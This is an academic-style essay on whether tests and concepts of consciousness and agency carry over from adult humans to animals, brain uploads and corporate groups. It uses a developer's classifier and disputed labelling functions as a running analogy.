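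Researchers sometimes defend a new test as a variant of an accepted one. Doctors accept that a patient who obeys spoken commands is conscious, so they may also accept brain scans that show an unresponsive patient imagining a game of tennis when asked to. This defence works only for the population in which the original test is already accepted.

Another defence appeals to a theory of consciousness, but Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously, most of them built around adult humans. The defence may also be circular, because researchers would need tests of consciousness to find out which theory is right.

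### The natural-kind strategy

Bayne and colleagues prefer to treat consciousness as a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature. This is the kind of fact that entitles a chemist to generalise from a few samples of bismuth but not from a few samples of wax. Their strategy works in stages:

1. Start with ordinary adults, whose reports of their experience people accept. Find tests that agree with these reports and with one another, and give those tests high credence.
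2. Use these credences as the starting point for neighbouring populations, such as sedated people, unresponsive patients, infants and animals closely related to us. Add new tests that were not applicable to ordinary adults.
3. Check which tests agree in each population. In an illustration with five tests and three neighbouring populations, tests 2 and 4 agree with each other in all three, while test 5 agrees with no other test in any of them.
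4. Revise the credence in every test, including its credence for ordinary adults. Look for an underlying feature that would explain the pattern of agreement.
5. Take the revised credences to more distant populations and repeat.

Their model is the history of the thermometer. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that sense. In the same way, we might one day use a well-supported test to correct our first impressions about which animals are conscious.

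Agreement between tests is useful because different tests are less likely to make the same mistake, but they still can. If all of them respond to the ability to report or use information, they will agree in humans even if none of them tracks experience itself. The developer faced the same problem with retrained classifiers, which can agree on a wrong answer.

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept the general strategy but object to its order. They want a wide range of animals in the first stage, because scientists can apply many tests to many species at different ages, which makes it easier to see which tests cluster. They complain that Bayne and colleagues left out nearly all the tests now used on animals. They also ask why a summary chart rated the complexity index as possibly applicable to AI but not to birds.

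Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, reply that they never meant to leave animals until last. They defend giving priority to adult humans by pointing out that scientists first validated each of the animal tests on people. For example, scientists connected rapid eye movements during sleep with experience only through human dream reports.

Both sides are partly right. Data on a hundred species might divide them neatly into two groups without showing which group, if either, is conscious, so researchers need human reports to label the groups. But humans alone provide too little variety to show which markers can occur without the others, and studying animals is a better way to find out than studying more ordinary adults.

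The order of the later stages depends on how distance from humans is measured. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that newborn babies are closer than adult octopuses to ordinary adult humans on one measure, but may be further away on another. They hope that research will settle which measure to use. Until it does, choosing a measure resembles the developer's choice of features, which determined whether octopuses counted as near her training data.

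### Whether there is one kind to find

Consciousness may not even be a single natural kind. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* argues that researchers should first ask whether any one cluster of properties supports generalisation across humans, animals and artificial systems. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, sees a serious difficulty for scientists who discover more than one candidate kind. If two brain mechanisms always operate together in humans, but octopuses have only one of them, human data can't show which mechanism consciousness depends on. In the same way, the developer's labels couldn't separate human form from goal organisation.

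Consciousness might also have a different basis in different creatures, in which case a search that starts from humans will find only the human version. Bayne and colleagues reply that any search has to start from agreed cases and that there is no evidence yet of several kinds of consciousness. The second reply is weak, because most of the evidence comes from humans. They have better support from measures of brain complexity, which have done well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma, although this evidence also comes mainly from humans.

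Negro and Mudrik illustrate the general problem with two examples. Someone who has seen a chicken's egg break can expect a seagull's egg to break too, because both have the same kind of shell. But an explanation of human digestion does not apply to cows. Scientists need to know whether experience is more like fragility or more like digestion, and they can't determine this from similarity alone.

One suggestion is to combine similarity with explanation. If a good model explains how a marker depends on experience in humans, and an animal has the same marker arranged in the same way, the best explanation may be that the animal is conscious. Shared ancestry can strengthen this argument. If two related species inherited a marker from a common ancestor, it is simpler to suppose that both also inherited its connection with experience than that one lineage kept the marker but changed what underlies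 it.

This argument is good for apes but much weaker for octopuses. Octopuses evolved complex brains separately from us, and their markers arose independently, so we can't argue that they and humans inherited the same arrangement.

The most informative animal tests use markers that people show only when they perceive something consciously. Brown and colleagues list procedures that separate conscious from unconscious perception, including masking, in which a second image makes the first invisible. If an animal's performance fails under the same conditions as a human's, that is better evidence of consciousness than skilled behaviour alone, because unconscious processing would be less likely to produce the same pattern.

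Even so, Negro and Mudrik conclude that current arguments of this type are weak. These arguments justify taking seriously the hypothesis that an animal is conscious, and sometimes acting on it to prevent harm, but they don't justify believing it.

### Uploads and organisational invariance

An upload has no living tissue or evolved markers of its own, but it is supposed to keep the functional organisation of a brain. Chalmers defines this organisation as a set of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on inputs. His principle of organizational invariance is that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation, in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience. If the principle is true and an upload meets its condition, the upload has the same kind of experience as the brain, whatever it is made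 of.

His arguments are about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The fading qualia argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system has the same organisation as Chalmers but no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into such a system by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did.
3. Along the way, his experience must either disappear suddenly or fade.
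4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has such a jump.
5. If it faded, there would be an intermediate system, Joe, who watches a basketball game and sincerely describes bright red uniforms while experiencing a dull pink. Joe would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon system is probably conscious.

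This argument leaves open whether a silicon system might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The dancing qualia argument addresses that possibility with a series of intermediate systems that divides the change from Chalmers to silicon into ten equal steps. If the silicon system sees blue, ten unnoticeable steps can't lead there from red, so two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in experience, although at most a tenth of their parts differ.

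The first system then gets a silicon copy of the circuit that distinguishes the second, and a switch between the old circuit and the copy. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. Since the organisation never changes, the subject would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the experience stays the same.

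John Searle had proposed another description of gradual replacement, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he can see. Chalmers answers that this realisation would be a new belief, and that nothing in the patient's brain could constitute it, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. This answer is convincing unless beliefs can change without a change in how the brain works.

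Chalmers also considers patients who are blind but deny it. They show that people can be badly wrong about their experience, but he points out that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is intact.

The weak step is the premise that rational subjects can't be so wrong about their own experience. Chalmers supports it with every familiar case of a conscious being, all of which have brains made of neurons. Applying it to Joe, whose brain is half silicon, extends a regularity to a new kind of entity. Someone who thinks that experience depends on biology while judgement depends on function would predict the mistakes Joe makes.

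Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it would not be absurd for introspection to miss a real change when the switch flips. The set-up guarantees that introspection would report no change, because whatever process detects changes receives the same signals before and after the flip. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) also hold that the dancing qualia argument has a gap that nobody can close.

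The same guarantee limits what an experiment could show. Chalmers imagines trying the switch on himself and expects to be more convinced afterwards, since he would report a constant red. But he would report this whether or not his experience had changed, so the report supports neither hypothesis. An upload's sincere statement that it is conscious has the same defect.

### Biology and physical causal structure

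Searle and Ned Block tie consciousness to something like human biology. They point to systems that have the right organisation but seem absurd to call conscious, such as the population of China passing messages in the pattern of a brain. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising for a mass of neurons to be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that because Block and Searle allow that aliens without neurons might be conscious, they need to explain which feature of neurons matters, and they have not done so. Their view is therefore incomplete, though it may still be true.

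Integrated information theory, a more definite alternative, identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects within a physical system. An ordinary computer can simulate every step of a brain's activity even though the physical parts of its processor are connected quite differently from the brain's. A supporter of the theory can therefore accept that a brain made of neuron-like chips is conscious but deny that an upload is.

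The replacement argument ends with chips wired like neurons, but an upload need not be wired that way. Chalmers tries to extend the argument with another series of cases, in which tiny agents take over the neurons' work and then each take on more of it, until a single agent does everything from written records. He holds that experience survives as long as the records preserve the original causal pattern. Critics who think experience depends on physical structure will say that it is lost during these steps.

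Organisational invariance could also be true even if no upload is ever conscious. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can realise the required organisation.

Neuroscientists could gather evidence on that possibility by finding out how much detail a copy must preserve and whether chips can do a neuron's job. They could also check whether a particular upload matches its original closely enough to count as having the same organisation. These findings would help establish whether an upload meets the principle's condition, but they would not show that the principle is true.

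### Groups as agents

A company has many bodies, and each of its human parts is already an agent. To count the company itself as an agent, the developer has to claim that agency doesn't depend on having a single body. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some groups really are agents over and above their members. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, restates their definition of an agent as something that has states representing how things are (beliefs), states representing how it would like them to be (desires), and a capacity to act on both. This definition has no condition about bodies.

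Shoppers in a supermarket do not meet the definition, because nothing organises them into a system with beliefs and desires of its own. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act jointly, but their individual intentions explain what they do. A firm or a court can meet the definition if its procedures produce decisions that it carries out.

The argument that such groups really are agents comes from social science. Successful theories, such as the economic theory of the firm, treat companies as agents that use information to pursue goals. List proposes that we should believe the things our best theories refer to are real, unless we find reason not to.

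A critic may answer that these theories are convenient summaries of what many individuals do. That position is harder to defend if a model of the firm as a single agent predicts its behaviour where models of its separate members fail, and easier if the firm changes course whenever one manager leaves.

List concedes that even a thermostat meets the definition in a very basic sense, although a mechanical explanation is simpler. The developer labelled thermostats non-agents, so to adopt his definition she must add a requirement, such as a minimum level of complexity, that excludes thermostats but not companies. Anyone using a causal definition of agency must also make choices that the definition doesn't settle.

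### Whether a nation could be conscious

Nothing so far implies that a company feels anything. List says that a group can be conscious in the sense of being aware of a fact, as when the FBI knows something about a case and can act on it, but he tentatively argues that groups don't have experiences.

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who hold that experience depends entirely on how matter is organised, should probably conclude that the United States is conscious. He starts with rabbits, which most materialists accept as conscious, and with intelligent aliens built very differently from us. One of his imaginary species has a brain spread over a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light. Another has a mammoth-like body containing ten million insects, which together enable it to hold conversations and love Shakespeare.

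If such aliens behave as intelligently as we do, he thinks it would be prejudice to deny them experience because of gaps between their parts. The United States also has gaps between its parts. It responds to threats, monitors itself and describes its positions to other countries, and he thinks it behaves at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

Schwitzgebel also compares the amount of information exchanged. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one in 300 of those cells responds to something that other people have made or done, the total is again 10¹⁴. This count is generous, since seeing a building is a very loose form of communication with its builders. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity is not enough and that organisation matters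 more.

David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, that the country's abilities may come mostly from those of individual people and little from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come from one visual subsystem that passes its result to the rest of the brain. The reply shows that the suggested principle needs refinement, but a country's parts may still be related differently from a rabbit's.

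According to integrated information theory, when one system contains another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that under this rule a sufficiently complex election could make every voter lose consciousness, and that one additional postal vote could trigger the loss. List nonetheless relies on the theory for his tentative conclusion that groups lack experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups can, at least in principle, integrate information in the way experience might require.

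Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a principle that would let materialists deny that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that the principle looks ad hoc, may not exclude all existing groups, and makes a group's experience depend on the internal details of its members. He is also unsure whether his own argument supports a conscious United States or only shows that nobody has a theory of consciousness general enough to trust on such cases.

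The evidence is therefore much better for corporate agency than for corporate experience. A developer who needs both concepts needs two sets of labels. If she trains one classifier on awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats, the data fit "agent" and "subject of experience" equally well. A "yes" for a company could then mean that it is an agent or make the much stronger claim that it has experiences. This ambiguity would be especially misleading in a moral decision, since many philosophers base moral standing on the capacity to feel pleasure or pain.

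### When people dispute the right answer

The developer can measure errors on sleepers against labels that nearly everyone accepts, but she has no such labels for companies. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, reads Philip Pettit as accepting a mild form of group consciousness, so even Pettit and his co-author on *Group agency* may disagree about whether to label groups as subjects of experience.

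An error rate always depends on a labelling function f, and here different views supply different functions. Suppose that two views, f₁ and f₂, disagree on a share s of the cases in D. Let a be the share on which the views agree and the classifier h contradicts both. Then

$$L_{D,f_1}(h) + L_{D,f_2}(h) = s + 2a$$

because a yes/no answer to a disputed case is wrong on exactly one of the two views. If one view counts every company as an agent and the other counts none, s is 1 and the two error rates sum to 1. A classifier that is 99% accurate on the first view is 1% accurate on the second, and no improvement in training can make it reliable on both.

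Taking a vote doesn't remove the difficulty. If 70% of a panel say that companies are agents, a classifier trained on the majority answer can reliably predict what the panel would say, but that doesn't show that the panel is right. The result can also depend on who is on the panel. List cites one study in which people were less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, and another suggesting that the intuition behind this varies between cultures.

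The developer can still make a precise claim by naming the view of agency she is using. For example, she could claim that the classifier is "reliable for agency in List and Pettit's functional sense, with thermostats excluded for lack of complexity". Others can check this if she also defines the complexity required. She could train separate classifiers for rival views, or have one classifier abstain wherever the views differ.

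Later science might settle a dispute by correcting judgments that people now treat as fixed, as happened with temperature. A classifier that scored badly against the old labels might then turn out to have been right. But no one can count on this, and some decisions can't wait for it. Bayne and colleagues note that people who fear overlooking a conscious being may prefer a test with high sensitivity even if its specificity is low. That preference reflects a judgment about which mistakes are worse and doesn't make the classifier's accuracy any less uncertain.

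| Kind and concept | Required invariance | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepers as persons | Ceasing to exercise a capacity one still has makes no difference | Sleepers wake up; the alternative ends a person in every dreamless sleep | Where a blocked capacity ends and a lost one begins |
| Animals as subjects of experience | Markers that go with experience in humans go with it in other species | Agreement between tests; shared ancestry; markers that people show only with conscious perception | The tests may track something that coincides with experience only in humans |
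| Uploads as subjects of experience | The same fine-grained organisation gives the same experience | The fading and dancing qualia arguments | Experience may depend on biology or physical causal structure, and reports could not reveal it |
| Groups as agents | Having one body makes no difference | A functional definition; successful theories of firms | The theories may only summarise what individuals do |
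| Groups as subjects of experience | Gaps between parts, and parts with experiences of their own, make no difference | Comparison with rabbits and imagined aliens | Groups may lack the integration that experience requires |
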